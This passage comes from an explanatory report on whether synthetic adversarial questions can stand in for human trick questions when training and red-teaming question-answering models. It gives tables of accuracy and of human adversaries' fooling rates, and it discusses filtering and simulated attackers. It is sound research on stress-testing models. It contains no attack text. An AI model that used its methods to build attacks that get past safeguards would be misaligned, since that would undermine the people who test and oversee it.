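| Ordinary human questions | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| Synthetic questions only | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |
| Ordinary human questions and human trick questions | 72.2 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Share of the human benefit | 72% | 70% | 70% |

Synthetic questions therefore provided about 70% of the benefit of human trick questions, but only after filtering. An earlier version with 87,598 unfiltered questions scored 44.1 on the BERT set, barely above the result for ordinary questions. The researchers then had six models answer each generated question, corrected or discarded questions with doubtful answers, and used about 381,000 questions. In red teaming, a comparable step would be to remove attacks that rewriting has turned into harmless requests.

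The 70% figure is probably too high for simulated attackers in general, because this generator had learned from 30,000 human trick questions. PersonaTeaming and PCAP don't train their attacker models on human attacks, so those models have much less information about how people behave.

The researchers also tested four versions of the target against new human adversaries, randomly assigning people to versions. Adversaries earned a 50-cent bonus for each question that fooled the target. The researchers limited everyone to 50 questions and gave each person's success rate equal weight, so that a few prolific people wouldn't dominate the result.

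| Training questions | Questions that fooled the target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary human questions | 20.7% |
| The same, plus human trick questions | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 8.8% |
| The same, plus another 1.5 million synthetic questions | 12.3% |

Adding synthetic questions to the human-written training questions halved the adversaries' success. This is good evidence that simulated attacks can supplement human data, but not that they can replace it, because the trial included no target trained only on synthetic questions. A target trained with the extra 1.5 million questions, which came from other Wikipedia passages, was easier to fool than one trained with the smaller synthetic set.
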